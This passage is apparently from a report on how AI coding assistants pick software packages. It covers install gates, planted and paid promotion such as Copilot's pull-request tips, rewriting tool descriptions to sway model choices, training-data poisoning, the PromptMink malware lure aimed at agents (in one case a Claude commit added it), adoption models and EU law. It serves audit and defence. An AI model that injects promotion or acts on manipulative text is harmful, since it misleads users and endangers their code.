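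- Give weight to evidence that a new package can have from the start, such as a publisher with a long record or a registry's confirmation that the package came from a particular public repository. Attackers can steal accounts, so this should shorten the wait, not remove it.
- Update the data behind the rules. Raj and Sahu suggest a monthly refresh of the list of popular packages and a watch on the rate of false alarms.

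An auditor should test the gate as well as the model, because the gate might replace a new package the model chose with an older rival. The auditor should run a sample of legitimate packages published in the past few months through the gate and record how many it refuses, for how long, and which packages the agent installs instead. The safety floor described earlier requires a responsive maintainer and no published vulnerability, and a new package can meet both conditions. If the gate also requires popularity, the company should be able to say how many attacks that extra rule has stopped.

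## Detecting planted and paid promotion

Injected promotion is text or a recommendation that someone places in an assistant's output, or in what the assistant reads, to favor a product for reasons other than the user's need. An install gate rarely catches it, because the promoted product exists and may be sound. Measuring how often the assistant picks each product isn't enough to reveal it either. An auditor has to find the text, then compare runs with and without it to show that it changed the assistant's choice. The method depends on who placed the text.

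| Who places it | Usual way in | How to get a run without it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's maker | The system prompt, or text that the product adds to its output | Use the same model in an independent harness |
| A paying sponsor | An advertisement beside the output | Use the same model on a plan without advertisements |
| A package's vendor | Plugins, skills, documentation | Remove the plugin, or give the agent a saved page without the passage |
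| An attacker | The same routes as a vendor | The same, on an isolated machine |

All four can also reach a model through its training data. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave a small open model extra training on text filled with one service's description, about 3.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) in total, and the model's preference for that provider grew. Nobody can take such text out of a finished model, so an auditor can only compare models trained before and after the text appeared.

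### The Copilot tips

The case with the fullest public record involves GitHub, the Microsoft-owned company that sells the coding agent Copilot. In February 2026, GitHub's *Assign issues to Copilot coding agent from Raycast* (2026) announced that users could send the agent tasks from Raycast, another company's free launcher for Windows and macOS. On March 24, GitHub began letting people ask Copilot to change an existing pull request directly. Previously, Copilot opened a separate pull request on top of it.

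Six days later Zach Manson, a developer in Melbourne, published a screenshot. A colleague had asked Copilot to correct a typo in a pull request. Copilot corrected it and added a tip to the pull request's description. The tip began "Quickly spin up Copilot coding agent tasks from anywhere" and named Raycast, with a link.

News sites published two counts of the tips, which measure different things. A search for the Raycast sentence returned about 11,000 pull requests, according to heise's *Advertisement or tip?* Neowin counted more than 1.5 million pull requests with any tip, including tips about using Copilot with Slack, Microsoft Teams and various code editors (quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Is Now Injecting Ads Into Pull Requests On GitHub*). The larger number matches a search for "START COPILOT CODING AGENT TIPS", a hidden comment that precedes each tip. Windows Central's *Microsoft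 denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026) mistakenly gave 11,000 as the number of results for the hidden comment.

Neither count measures how many developers had Manson's experience. In pavo-etc's *Copilot edited an ad into my PR*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one commenter traced the tips back to May 2025. Another objected that Copilot had created the 1.5 million pull requests itself, at users' request. This is probably true of most of them, since Copilot had been able to edit other people's pull requests in this way for only six days. Neowin also reported tips on GitLab, a rival site, but a commenter pointed out that one example had been imported, presumably from GitHub.

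GitHub and its staff explained the tips differently. Tim Rogers, who manages the Copilot product, wrote on Hacker News that the team had put them in the agent's pull requests to help developers learn new ways to use the agent, and called this "the wrong judgement call". Martin Woodward, the vice president for developer relations, wrote on X that the tips had been fine in Copilot's own pull requests but became "icky" once Copilot could edit anybody's. In its formal statement, GitHub said it had no plans to include advertisements and blamed a "programming logic issue" for showing a tip in the wrong context.

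These accounts are compatible if GitHub meant to publish the tips and the bug only spread them to pull requests that people had written. The feature had its own hidden marker and had been in use for ten months, so it was no accident. Neowin's *GitHub Copilot ads in PRs were due to a "programming logic issue"* reports that Woodward also said the Raycast tip had appeared more often than intended and that GitHub had no formal advertising arrangement with partners such as Raycast. A Raycast employee wrote on Hacker News that the company had learned of the tip from that discussion, and Windows Latest reports that Raycast's developers denied any advertising deal. No public evidence contradicts these statements. According to another commenter, the link led to GitHub's own instructions for using Copilot with Raycast, so the tip advertised Copilot at least as much as Raycast. GitHub removed the tips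 from all pull requests, and Woodward said they would not return.

Whether anyone paid for the tip makes little difference to an audit. Copilot was asked to correct a typo, which had nothing to do with a launcher, so the tip was injected promotion. It didn't change which packages Manson's project used. Windows Central raises the possibility of a slower effect, which nobody has measured. GitHub trains on data from individual Copilot users unless they opt out, so later models could learn from text that contains the tips.

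### Coding assistants with advertisements

Some coding assistants have openly carried paid advertising. In October 2025, Amp introduced a free version of its coding agent, funded by ads from companies that sell developer tools, including Prisma, PlanetScale and WorkOS (Amp, 2025). Amp matched the ads to the user's code, and users could ask the agent to help them try an advertised product. The company said it showed the ads separately and that they never influenced the agent's responses. By May 2026 it had dropped them. Ad sales had reached a rate of more than $10 million a year, but Amp said this no longer paid for enough use of the newest models.

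Freebuff, a free coding agent that runs on open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi, carries advertisements. Carbon Ads' *Publisher Spotlight* reports its makers' claim that the ads are small text notices that appear between the agent's turns and never inside the code. Carbon Ads is an advertising network that earns money from those notices. Its profile also repeats Freebuff's figure of more than 230,000 developers. Socket's *freebuff* page shows about 17,000 weekly downloads from npm, which suggests that far fewer people install it in a typical week, though the browser version needs no install. One of the advertisers was MongoDB, the database that Claude Code never picked in Ong and Vikati's study.

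Many people also write code with ChatGPT, where OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, and had launched them in five more countries, including the United Kingdom and Japan, by August 11 (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The ads appear below answers on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says they run on separate systems from the model and advertisers can't shape or rank answers. It describes no placements in Codex. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of sponsored links, advertisers' influence and product placements that users didn't request. Its post *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from answers would give a company a reason to keep people using its product longer. This argument also suits Anthropic's interests, because its revenue comes from subscriptions and business contracts. The post also says that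 Anthropic may revisit the decision and would do so openly.

All these assurances come from the companies. Separate systems would stop an advertiser from editing an answer directly, but text from an advertisement can still reach the model. ChatGPT normally doesn't receive the advertisements shown with its answers, but it does receive one if the user chooses to ask about it. With the right memory setting, it can then refer to that conversation in later chats, so an auditor should start from an account with no such history.

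An auditor could test Amp's kind of promise by comparing how often the assistant picks Prisma on the free and paid plans. Both plans would have to use the same model, which they did not when Amp's free version began. The auditor would also have had to run the sessions by hand instead of scripting them, because Amp's *The Frontier Is Now Free* says that the company couldn't show advertisements in non-interactive sessions and charged for those instead. An extension from another company can also add advertisements to an assistant whose maker shows none, so the record of a run should list the installed extensions.

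### The trade in being picked

Vendors can influence an agent without buying advertisements by writing content for it. Vercel said in April that coding agents started more than 30% of its deployments. Armature quotes this figure to persuade vendors, its potential customers, that their survival will depend on agents' choices.

Much of this work is ordinary documentation in a form that suits a model, such as an llms.txt file, a skill or the descriptions in a plugin. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found that agents use instruction files more than any other documents inside a project. It recorded no case of an agent following a reference from one document to another. Agents also ran tests immediately after consulting documentation only about a quarter as often as expected. That is a correlation, and the agents may have had code to write first. Still, a vendor has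 most to gain from a line in AGENTS.md or a skill, and a false claim there could go untested for a while.

Agents' search habits also help vendors. Armature found that Codex used search operators in about nine of ten web queries, for instance to restrict the results to one website. In one query, Codex looked for login features only on the site of Auth0, which sells login systems, so what it learned about Auth0 from that search came from Auth0. Claude Code searches less often than Codex but opens three times as many pages when it does.

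Honest documentation describes what a package does, what it can't do and how to install it. A statement such as "Reads files up to 2 GB; does not support streaming" is useful to people and agents, and anyone can check it. An instruction such as "Always choose this package for file handling" is manipulative because it pushes the reader to pick the package without giving any information about it. Other forms of manipulation include invented endorsements, boasts that nobody could verify, and text that agents can read but people can't see.

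The boundary is less clear for wording that is true but carefully chosen. Blankenstein and colleagues found that, among the features they could interpret, the best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a tool's description matched the user's request. A vendor who rewrites a vague description in users' own words will be chosen more often, and has done nothing wrong. Skills are harder to judge, because someone may install a database company's skill for one project and not notice its instruction to use that database everywhere. A fair practical test is whether the vendor would be happy for the user to read the text next to the recommendation.

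### How much a description can change

Models favour some tools over others even when nobody has tampered with the descriptions. For each of ten jobs, Blankenstein and colleagues gave seven models a choice among five online services that could do it. An even split would give each service 20% of the picks. Reaching it would mean moving between 25% of picks (for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp) and 37% (for Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to another service. The maximum is 80%, when one service gets every pick. The order of the list mattered about as much, with corresponding figures of 17% to 50%. The paper's combined score, the average of the two measures, ranges from 0.25 to 0.38.

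Deliberate rewording has much larger effects. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) changed the name and description of one service out of five, but not the service itself. They also tried adding one fixed promotional passage. The table shows how often each model then picked the service.

| Model | Original text | Reworded by software | Fixed promotional passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
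| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

The figures for reworded text are slightly too high because they give the best of several attempts, but luck can't explain a rise from 20% to 82%. The crude passage beat the tailored rewording on five of the six models, which helps auditors a little because a stock boast is easy to search for. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports a similar result for GPT-4.1, which used a tool with one added promotional sentence more than seven times as often as otherwise identical tools without it.

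Reading the descriptions is not a reliable way to detect manipulation. In *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026), manipulated descriptions succeeded in up to 92% of attempts, and people in the user study could not tell them from honest ones. Sneh and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions before the model saw them made its choices more even but didn't remove the problem.

These experiments showed the model all the options in a list of tools. Agents choose among plugins in a similar way, but an agent that recalls a package from training may never read its description. The effect on package choice is probably smaller and depends on how often the agent looks packages up. Most of the models tested are also from 2025 or earlier.

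### PromptMink

Attackers have tried the same approach with packages. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs named PromptMink and attributes to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. Over seven months, ReversingLabs found more than 300 versions of 60 packages, nearly all on npm.

The attackers used two layers of packages. The first layer was bait, such as @solana-launchpad/sdk, which offered real functions for cryptocurrency programs and contained no malicious code. Each bait package had many dependencies. Most were well known and harmless, but one or two came from the second layer and stole passwords and keys. When npm removed one of these second-layer packages on October 7, 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and made the bait depend on it instead, so the bait kept its record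 and reputation. Later versions hid the malicious code in compiled files, which a model can't easily read.

These packages had long, boastful documentation about how well they did their jobs. Pezo infers that it was written for coding agents looking for a package that fitted their task exactly, and notes that attackers can test such a lure on a model before publishing it, which they can't do with a human victim. Two cases support the inference. In January 2026, a bot on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, wrote that @solana-launchpad/sdk had a function the bot needed. On February 28, Claude Opus co-authored a commit that added @solana-launchpad/sdk to openpaw-graveyard, an automated cryptocurrency trader, along with the malicious package it depended on.

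Pezo goes further and says that the packages fooled agents more successfully than people. Two cases can't establish that, and the post doesn't count the people who installed the packages without an agent. A co-author line also doesn't show who chose the package, because the developer could have named it in the request. ReversingLabs sells the scanning it recommends, but its account of the code is detailed enough for others to check. An install gate that examined only the package named in the command would have let the bait through, so a gate also needs to examine transitive dependencies.

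### Finding a source and testing it

An audit usually begins with a suspicious sentence or an unexpected package recommendation. If the sentence looks like a template, the auditor can search public code and pull requests for its exact words, as people did with the Raycast tip. The auditor should also search for any hidden marker and count the results of each search separately. Reading a sample of the results by hand will show how many are imports, quotations or complaints about the tip. The auditor can also check who edited the text, since the author of a pull request may not have written all of it. An exact-text search won't find a recommendation that the model words differently each time.

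Session logs are more useful for those. The log has to include, in order, everything the model read: the instruction files, plugin descriptions, search results and pages. The auditor then looks for where the product's name first appears. If it first appears in a page that the agent opened, that page may have introduced it. In the Auth0 search, the name was already in the query, so the idea came from something earlier, such as the model's training or the request. If the maker's system prompt is missing from the log, the best substitute is to run the same model in an independent harness.

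The log shows only the order of events. To show that a source changed the pick, the auditor needs paired runs in which only the source differs and the tasks, model and project stay the same. Lulla and Zhang plan a test of this kind for instruction files. Some runs will have a file listing approved packages, some will have a file listing prohibited packages, and a third group will have neither. Both lists draw on the same five most-downloaded packages for each task, so any difference in picks between those two groups should come from the approval or prohibition rather than the choice of candidates.

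Suppose, as an invented example, that an auditor suspects a database company's plugin. In 300 runs without the plugin, the agent picks the company's database 36 times (12%). In 300 runs with it, the agent does so 63 times (21%). The difference and its 95% interval are

(0.21 − 0.12) ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/300 + 0.21 × 0.79/300) = 0.09 ± 0.059

or +9 percentage points, with an interval from about 3 to 15. The plugin very probably raised the pick share, though perhaps by only a little.

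That interval is valid only if the runs are independent. With 30 tasks run ten times each, it could be as wide as −10 to +28, although comparing the two groups task by task narrows it somewhat.

The 9-point rise also doesn't show that the plugin's wording is to blame, because its commands are a legitimate reason to prefer the database. The auditor should therefore add a third group of runs with the same commands and a plain description of them. If the agent picks the database in about 21% of those runs too, the commands explain the rise, and if the share falls back to about 12%, the promotional wording explains it. When the prompt lists several plugins, the auditor should also rotate their order, because it strongly affects the choice.

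The last step is a disclosure check. The auditor lists who pays whom, using the maker's published sponsors and partners as well as the vendor's own announcements, and then looks at what the user saw before the install. Amp's list of advertisers made this easy. A deal that neither side has announced won't appear on any such list, and a vendor who writes persuasive documentation owes the assistant's maker nothing, so there may be no payment to find. In that case the report can still publish the text, the two pick shares and the interval. (Whether the law required a label is a separate question.)

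## Estimating the effect on package adoption

An assistant's picks matter to the wider ecosystem only if they change which packages people use. If developers would have installed PostgreSQL anyway, an assistant that recommends it in every run has no effect on its adoption.

The main worry is a feedback loop. Developers publish code that uses a package, the code enters the training data of later models, those models pick the package more often, and more developers use it. Ong describes this loop for coding agents but acknowledges that Amplifying hasn't measured the whole loop. Twist and colleagues raise the same concern and add that the loop could slow the adoption of newer, better tools. The evidence is stronger for some steps of the loop than for others.

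| Link | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| Wider use puts more of a package's code into training data | Very little for individual packages, though the link is plausible |
| Training data shapes picks | Models favour established packages, but a package's frequency in the data may not predict how much it gains |
| Picks change what projects use | One natural experiment, on the autocomplete tools of 2021 |
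| The added use changes the next model's picks | Nothing yet |

### A simple model of the loop

Suppose assistants make a share a of the new choices in some category and pick the leading package with probability p. People make the other choices and copy the leader's current share, s. The leader's share of new choices is then

ap + (1 − a)s

With a = 0.3, p = 0.9 and s = 0.4, this gives 0.27 + 0.28 = 0.55. Without assistants, it would have stayed at 0.40.

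If every project chose again each year, the leader's share would be 0.55 after one year, 0.66 after two and 0.73 after three. The gap between s and p shrinks by 30% a year, so the share tends to 0.9. Any a above zero leads to the same limit, and a affects only how fast the share approaches it. The change can be very slow because most projects keep the packages they have. If only a fifth of projects choose each year, the gap shrinks by 6% a year and takes about 11 years to halve, which is far longer than most models stay in use.

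The leading package's share tends toward p, the rate at which assistants pick it, so it can fall as well as rise. A popular package that assistants never pick, like Redux in the Claude Code tests, would slowly disappear.

The result also depends heavily on people copying. If they instead used their own judgement and picked the leader 40% of the time regardless of its share, the leader's share of new choices would stay at 0.55 rather than approach 0.9. In that case, *a* would determine where the market ends up as well as how fast it gets there.

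So far p has been fixed, but retraining can make it follow s. If p equals s, assistants copy the market just as people do, and on average they change nothing. If models exaggerate a lead, the outcome is very different. With two packages, one possible rule is

p = s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

A package with 60% of the use then gets 69% of the assistants' picks, and its rival with 40% gets 31%. The package that starts ahead extends its lead until it has nearly all of the use. No study has yet estimated how a package's share of picks, p, depends on its share of use, s, so it is unknown which case is closer to reality.

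The exaggerating case resembles a model of lock-in that the economist Brian Arthur published in 1989. People with different tastes choose one after another between two technologies, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Once chance has put one far enough ahead, even people who would have preferred the other choose it, and the market can get stuck with the worse technology. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) warns of lock-in in the market for language models, but also argues that rapid technical progress keeps any leader from becoming secure.

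Both points also apply to packages. Assistants write better code with widely used tools, so a tool's popularity benefits its next user, as in Arthur's model. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* calls the resulting disadvantage for niche languages an "AI Productivity Tax". But a new model can suddenly reverse p. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly picked Prisma, while Opus 4.6 picked only Drizzle. Lock-in is a serious danger only if adoption moves faster than such reversals occur.

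### Do people copy popularity?

Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, ran two field experiments in 2023 to test whether making a package look popular increases its downloads. In the first, they took 622 new Python packages and asked acquaintances to star 100 of them on GitHub. They also bought 50 stars for each of 25 of those 100 packages. The median package gained about 19 stars from acquaintances alone, and 69 with the purchased ones. Over the following months, neither group's downloads differed measurably from those of the other packages. In the second experiment, they used a script to download each of 4,814 packages 100 times. Later downloads of these packages did not rise relative to those of 19,102 packages they had left alone.

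This is evidence against the simplest kind of copying, in which people choose a package because they see a big number. The evidence isn't strong, because the boosts were small and the second experiment could reliably detect only rises in average downloads above about 83%. People may also copy colleagues or tutorials, which buying stars would not affect. Shen and Sood suggest that developers look past star counts because a bad dependency wastes their time, but that an agent installing packages with little supervision may not look past them. If they are right about developers, assistants would change the market less than the copying model implies.

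The size of a is also uncertain. It is a share of package choices, not of code or pull requests, and it counts only choices that somebody keeps. Twist and Zhang found that maintainers merged 57% of the agent pull requests that added a dependency, compared with 73% of all agent pull requests in the study. The packages most often added were mostly for testing and development, so a may be much higher for test tools than for databases.

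### A natural experiment with Copilot

The best evidence that assistants' package choices change adoption comes from GitHub Copilot's early history as an autocomplete tool. Copilot fully supported Python but not R, another language for data analysis. *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software* (Batikas, 2026) used this difference to estimate Copilot's effect. In October 2021, Copilot became available in more code editors, and the number of people with access jumped from under 5,000 to about 100,000 within a month. If Copilot affected adoption, Python packages should have diverged from R packages after that date. Over 36 months, the study followed 1,351 packages published in both languages.

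Python's dependencies became more concentrated relative to R's. The loss of variety was equivalent to a 3% drop in the number of equally used packages, from 961 to about 933. The table shows what happened to individual packages, grouped by how many others depended on them beforehand.

| Packages | Change in downloads | Change in new dependents per month |
|---|---|---|
| All | +10.3% | Not significant |
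| Lowest quarter | Not significant | Not significant |
| Second quarter | +8.7% | Not significant |
| Third quarter | +29.0% | Not significant |
| Highest quarter | +8.8% | +0.219 |

Downloads rose for most groups, but only the most established packages gained dependents. Their gain was small, about one extra dependent every four and a half months. Packages outside the top quarter showed no measurable loss. This is discouraging for a new package, though not disastrous, because more people tried the less established packages but didn't build on them any more often.

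The main threat to this result is that something else changed Python relative to R after October 2021, such as the boom in AI software, much of it written in Python. Batikas found no effect when he set the date of the change to October 2020, but that check can't rule out a later shock. The AI boom is less likely to explain a second comparison, in which Rust became about 5% more concentrated relative to Haskell, because neither language is central to AI.

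Batikas also asked models similar to Copilot's to complete real lines of code that load packages. The models suggested packages from the top quarter 2.33 times as often as others. They also favored top-quarter packages in R, but adoption gains appeared only in Python, where Copilot was available. The models' suggestions predicted a package's gains, but how often it occurred in the training data did not. This doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the loop, in which more public code leads directly to more suggestions and more use.

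Batikas regards the estimate as a lower bound because in 2021 a person still decided what went into the manifest, and agents now write it themselves. That is plausible, but today's agents also search the web and sometimes prefer newer packages, so their effect could be larger but favour different packages.

### Wider choice for each developer

Other research suggests that AI leads individual developers to try more new libraries. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs et al., 2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions, applied it to 31 million functions on GitHub, and compared each developer's output at different levels of AI use. When AI wrote 30% of their functions, the American average at the end of 2024, developers adopted 2.2% more new libraries and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries than they would have without AI.

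Daniotti and colleagues say that their design is not optimised for identifying causes. Starting an unfamiliar kind of project may lead a developer to use both more AI and more new packages. Checks on the years before AI tools existed found no link between measured AI use and new packages, which rules out some classifier errors but not this explanation.

The result is compatible with Batikas' finding, because each developer can use a wider range of packages while use as a whole becomes more concentrated. This would happen if 100 developers who had never used NumPy all added it. Daniotti and colleagues also found more combinations that nobody had used before, but these can also consist of well-known packages. The 2.2% is therefore weak evidence that obscure packages are gaining users.

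### The careers of package authors

If assistants mainly help packages that are already successful, the same contributors should succeed more consistently than before. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) looked for this change in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*. They measured the success of each contributor's projects by how many packages came to depend on them, then estimated how much of the variation came from a stable personal factor, which includes visibility and position as well as skill.

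Ibrahim and Zaki's main comparison covers 421 people who were active both in 2015–2019 and from January 2023 onward. The stable factor's share rose from 0.294 to 0.381. It also rose in an earlier group whose careers had merely grown longer, long before ChatGPT. The estimated difference between the two rises was +0.035 (95% interval −0.218 to +0.230), so they detected no break.

That interval includes large changes in either direction relative to the starting value of 0.294. The study compares periods and doesn't observe who used AI, but its timing is a bigger limitation. It allowed each project 24 months to attract dependents, and the data end in September 2025, so every project from the later period in the main comparison began by September 2023, well before coding agents became common. The study also excludes newcomers by design. The result is fair evidence against an upheaval among established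 authors in the early ChatGPT period, but it provides almost no evidence about how agents treat a new author's package.

### More packages and more downloads

More recent data show that the supply of packages is growing quickly. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) report in *The Customer Is the Builder* that the number of new packages per month on PyPI grew by 26% a year before ChatGPT, by 1% a year from December 2022 to January 2025, and by 23% a year after coding agents arrived in February 2025. On crates.io, the registry for Rust, the rates were 39%, 19% and 123%. The acceleration remains when they count only PyPI projects with a second release within 90 days, so one-off uploads don't explain it.

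Downloads also grew faster after February 2025. Their yearly growth factor was about 1.3 times as high as before on PyPI and 1.8 times on npm, although much of the npm increase reversed an earlier slowdown. Malo and colleagues don't claim that agents caused either trend. The date that best fits the acceleration in new packages varies by registry from August 2024 to August 2025, and spam and changes in registry policy may have contributed.

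A larger supply doesn't guarantee more use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and found that AI tools raised commits by up to 180%, but that the gains were much smaller at stages closer to finished software. It also found more new applications without a matching rise in total use, as Malo and colleagues note. If packages follow the same pattern, the average new package will get fewer users than before, even if assistants treat every package fairly.

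### Why download counts mislead

A registry counts a download whenever a machine fetches a package, so automated test servers inflate the figures. Agents inflate them further when they start every task in a fresh environment. Suppose 1,000 projects use a package and each installs it twice a month, for 2,000 downloads. If agents working on the same projects install the package 50 times a month in each, they add 50,000 downloads but no new users. Caches cause the opposite error, because a machine that keeps a copy doesn't fetch the package again.

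Analysts usually remove PyPI downloads by known automated programs, such as those that copy the whole registry. This helps less than it seems to, because the filter is based on the program that installed the package, not on who or what ran that program. Shen and Sood's script made roughly 480,000 downloads that were counted as human because they came through an ordinary installer. Downloads by an agent that runs "pip install" would be counted as human too.

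Other measures often give different results from downloads. *ADK Arena* (2026) compared 51 frameworks for building AI agents and found that AutoGen ranked third by GitHub stars, with 57,500, but 13th by downloads, with 1.4 million a month. The comparison also counted the repositories that depended on each framework and the dependency files that named it.

New dependents are the best of these measures for estimating adoption. An auditor can count the projects that add a package to their manifest each month and check how many still list it 90 days later. Counting distinct owners as well keeps one prolific agent user from being mistaken for many adopters. The estimate covers only public code because private projects aren't visible. The choice of measure matters a great deal. In Batikas' results, downloads rose by 10.3% across the whole sample, while new dependents showed no significant change.

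### When the assistant writes the code itself

An assistant can also reduce adoption by writing a function instead of installing a package, as recent Claude models did in about a fifth of their picks. If assistants in the simple model do this 20% of the time, the leader's share of new choices falls from 0.55 to 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.28, or just under 0.50. Its rivals also lose some share, and a study that measures only shares among installed packages would miss most of the leader's loss.

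Earlier models seemed less reluctant to use packages. *Is ChatGPT a Good Software Librarian?* (2024) found that ChatGPT used third-party libraries in 48.3% of cases, compared with 38.7% for accepted answers written by people. The tasks differed from those in the Claude tests, so this doesn't prove that models have become more reluctant to use packages.

Data on purchases are mixed. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents reported that their organisation had not bought some software product or feature because it could make its own version with coding agents. In a 2026 Stack Overflow survey, only 18.6% of developers who build in-house tools said they were replacing paid vendors. In-house software fell from 14.0% of US software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025. A real increase in output might not show up in that share, because the national accounts value in-house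 software by what developers earn, and agents let the same staff build more.

A lost software sale can increase package adoption, because a company that cancels a subscription and builds its own tool will probably build it from free packages. The packages most at risk of losing users are probably very small ones, which an agent can replace with thirty lines of code. Few agents would try to replace a large system such as PostgreSQL.

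### What happens to maintainers' income

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of how a package can gain users while its maintainers lose money. In the model, developers invest in creating a package before they know how good it will be, then publish it if the expected reward covers the fixed cost of packaging and upkeep. Users choose a package and use it either directly or through an AI assistant. Only direct users bring a reward, because they read the documentation, discover paid services and add to the maintainer's reputation.

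In this model, AI makes software easier to build, which encourages new packages, but if a share v of users work through AI, the reward per user falls to 1 − v of its old level. The number of published packages is proportional to that reward, so it falls by 70% when v = 0.7. With the paper's preferred values, its formulas also give a 5% fall in average quality and a 36% fall in the benefit to users, despite the better tools. If developers used AI but users still dealt with projects directly, the same formulas would give 16% more development and a 5% increase in the benefit to users.

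With v = 0.7, the reward per user can fall by only about 11% before development drops below its old level. To prevent that, each AI user would have to bring in at least 84% as much as a direct user, or 84% of income would have to come from sources, such as grants, that don't depend on how people use the package.

The paper's most striking example is Tailwind CSS, a package for styling web pages. Its creator reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, while its downloads kept rising. This matches the model's prediction, but it is one project, and the downloads may overstate the growth in users for the reasons given above. Stack Overflow is a broader example. Koren and colleagues cite research that attributes to ChatGPT a fall of about 25% in the site's activity within six months. Malo and colleagues count 986 new questions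 there in September 2026, compared with a monthly average of 112,934 in 2022, although the decline began years before ChatGPT.

Several of the model's assumptions make its forecast look too bleak. Many maintainers earn a salary from a company that needs the package, and their pay doesn't depend on visits to the documentation. Koren and colleagues cite a survey estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as staff time. They also took their estimate of how readily users switch between packages from a study of video games, because nobody had measured it for software packages.

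The fixed cost of publishing matters even more. In the model, the number of published packages depends on the reward divided by this cost. If AI also cut the cost of packaging, documentation and upkeep by 70%, the number would not fall. The recent surge in new packages fits falling costs better than a collapse in publishing, but the model describes the long run, and maintainers may take years to stop publishing.

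Maintainers seem to benefit from AI tools. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer, 2024) found that Copilot raised the number of new versions of Python packages by about 10% relative to matched packages. Commits that added a new function rose by 20% and other commits by 49%, so much of the extra work probably went into improving existing code. This helps established packages stay ahead, but it doesn't replace lost income.

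Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers according to use, as Spotify does with musicians. That would restore some income, but it would also mean that maintainers earn money each time an assistant picks their package. Packages that assistants already favour would get most of the revenue, and a new package would get almost nothing until assistants began to pick it. Paying by downloads would be particularly unwise because a simple script can produce half a million of them. The number of projects that keep depending on a package would be harder to fake, and a fixed minimum payment for widely needed but rarely noticed packages would make income depend less on what assistants pick.

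### Designs that could show cause

Batikas' comparison appears to be the only natural experiment on package adoption so far, and it predates coding agents. Other study designs could test how current assistants affect adoption.

One way to estimate the effect is to compare adoption of packages released just before and just after a model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. *AI is stifling tech adoption* (vale.rocks) argues that assistants can't properly support a new technology until a later model has trained on it. If so, packages that miss the cutoff should spread more slowly. But a sharp difference at the cutoff is unlikely, because the training data includes only a month of code and articles about a package released a month earlier, and the model may have learned little about it. Models also have different cutoffs, and agents can search the web. It would be better to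 ask each model about each package without giving it any tools, then compare adoption of the packages it can describe with adoption of similar ones it can't.

A change of default model offers a cleaner test, because it happens on a known day and most users don't choose it. Suppose a coding product replaces a model that picks Drizzle in 20% of runs with one that picks it in 100%. If Drizzle's share of new choices across all projects then rises by 8 percentage points, assistants of that kind make about a tenth of the choices:

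a = 0.08 / (1.00 − 0.20) = 0.1

The auditor should subtract any change among projects without signs of AI use, since Drizzle may have been gaining users anyway. The auditor can also check categories in which both models pick the same package, because adoption should not change there.

Researchers can also estimate the effect from sudden losses of access. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used a ban on ChatGPT to estimate its effect on the output of GitHub users. The same design could show whether developers' new dependencies became more varied while the ban lasted.

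Randomising an assistant's suggestions would give the clearest estimate of their effect on adoption. When two packages suit a task equally well, the assistant's maker could randomise which one the assistant proposes, then check which package the project still uses after 90 days. Detecting a rise in a package's share from 40% to 50% would take about 385 projects in each group. Only the makers can run this test on ordinary users, and they should tell those users about it. An employer could run a smaller version by randomising which of two approved packages each new project's instruction file recommends, then counting how often developers replace it.

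## Legal and company rules on recommendations

Most of the rules that could apply to a coding assistant's package recommendations come from laws written for search engines, marketplaces and advertisers. They apply mainly when someone paid for the recommendation, the recommender owns the product, or the user is misled. A recommendation that is unfair to a good package but meets none of these conditions usually breaks none of these rules.

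### The European ban on self-preferencing

The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", companies that the European Commission has designated for particular services. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own products above similar ones from other companies, and requires "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory" conditions for the ranking. A coding agent usually names only one product, but that would not exempt it, because the Act's definition of ranking applies "irrespective of whether only one result is presented or communicated".

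The obstacle to applying the Digital Markets Act is that no AI assistant is among the seven gatekeepers' 23 designated services listed in the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The Act has a category for virtual assistants, but it is still empty. *Regulating artificial intelligence*, an analysis by the law firm Hausfeld, quotes the Act's definition of a virtual assistant as software that processes requests and, based on them, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". The drafters were thinking of Siri and Alexa. An agent that sets up a hosted database on request fits this definition about as well as Siri does, but an autocomplete tool fits it badly.

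In its April review the Commission decided that the Act needed no amendment, but said it would assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants. By June, companies including Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were telling the Commission how many people use their assistants (Crofts, 2026, *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation*). At the end of July the Commission acknowledged that designating ChatGPT was possible (Bonini, 2026, *Chatgpt e Roblox nel mirino dell'UE*).

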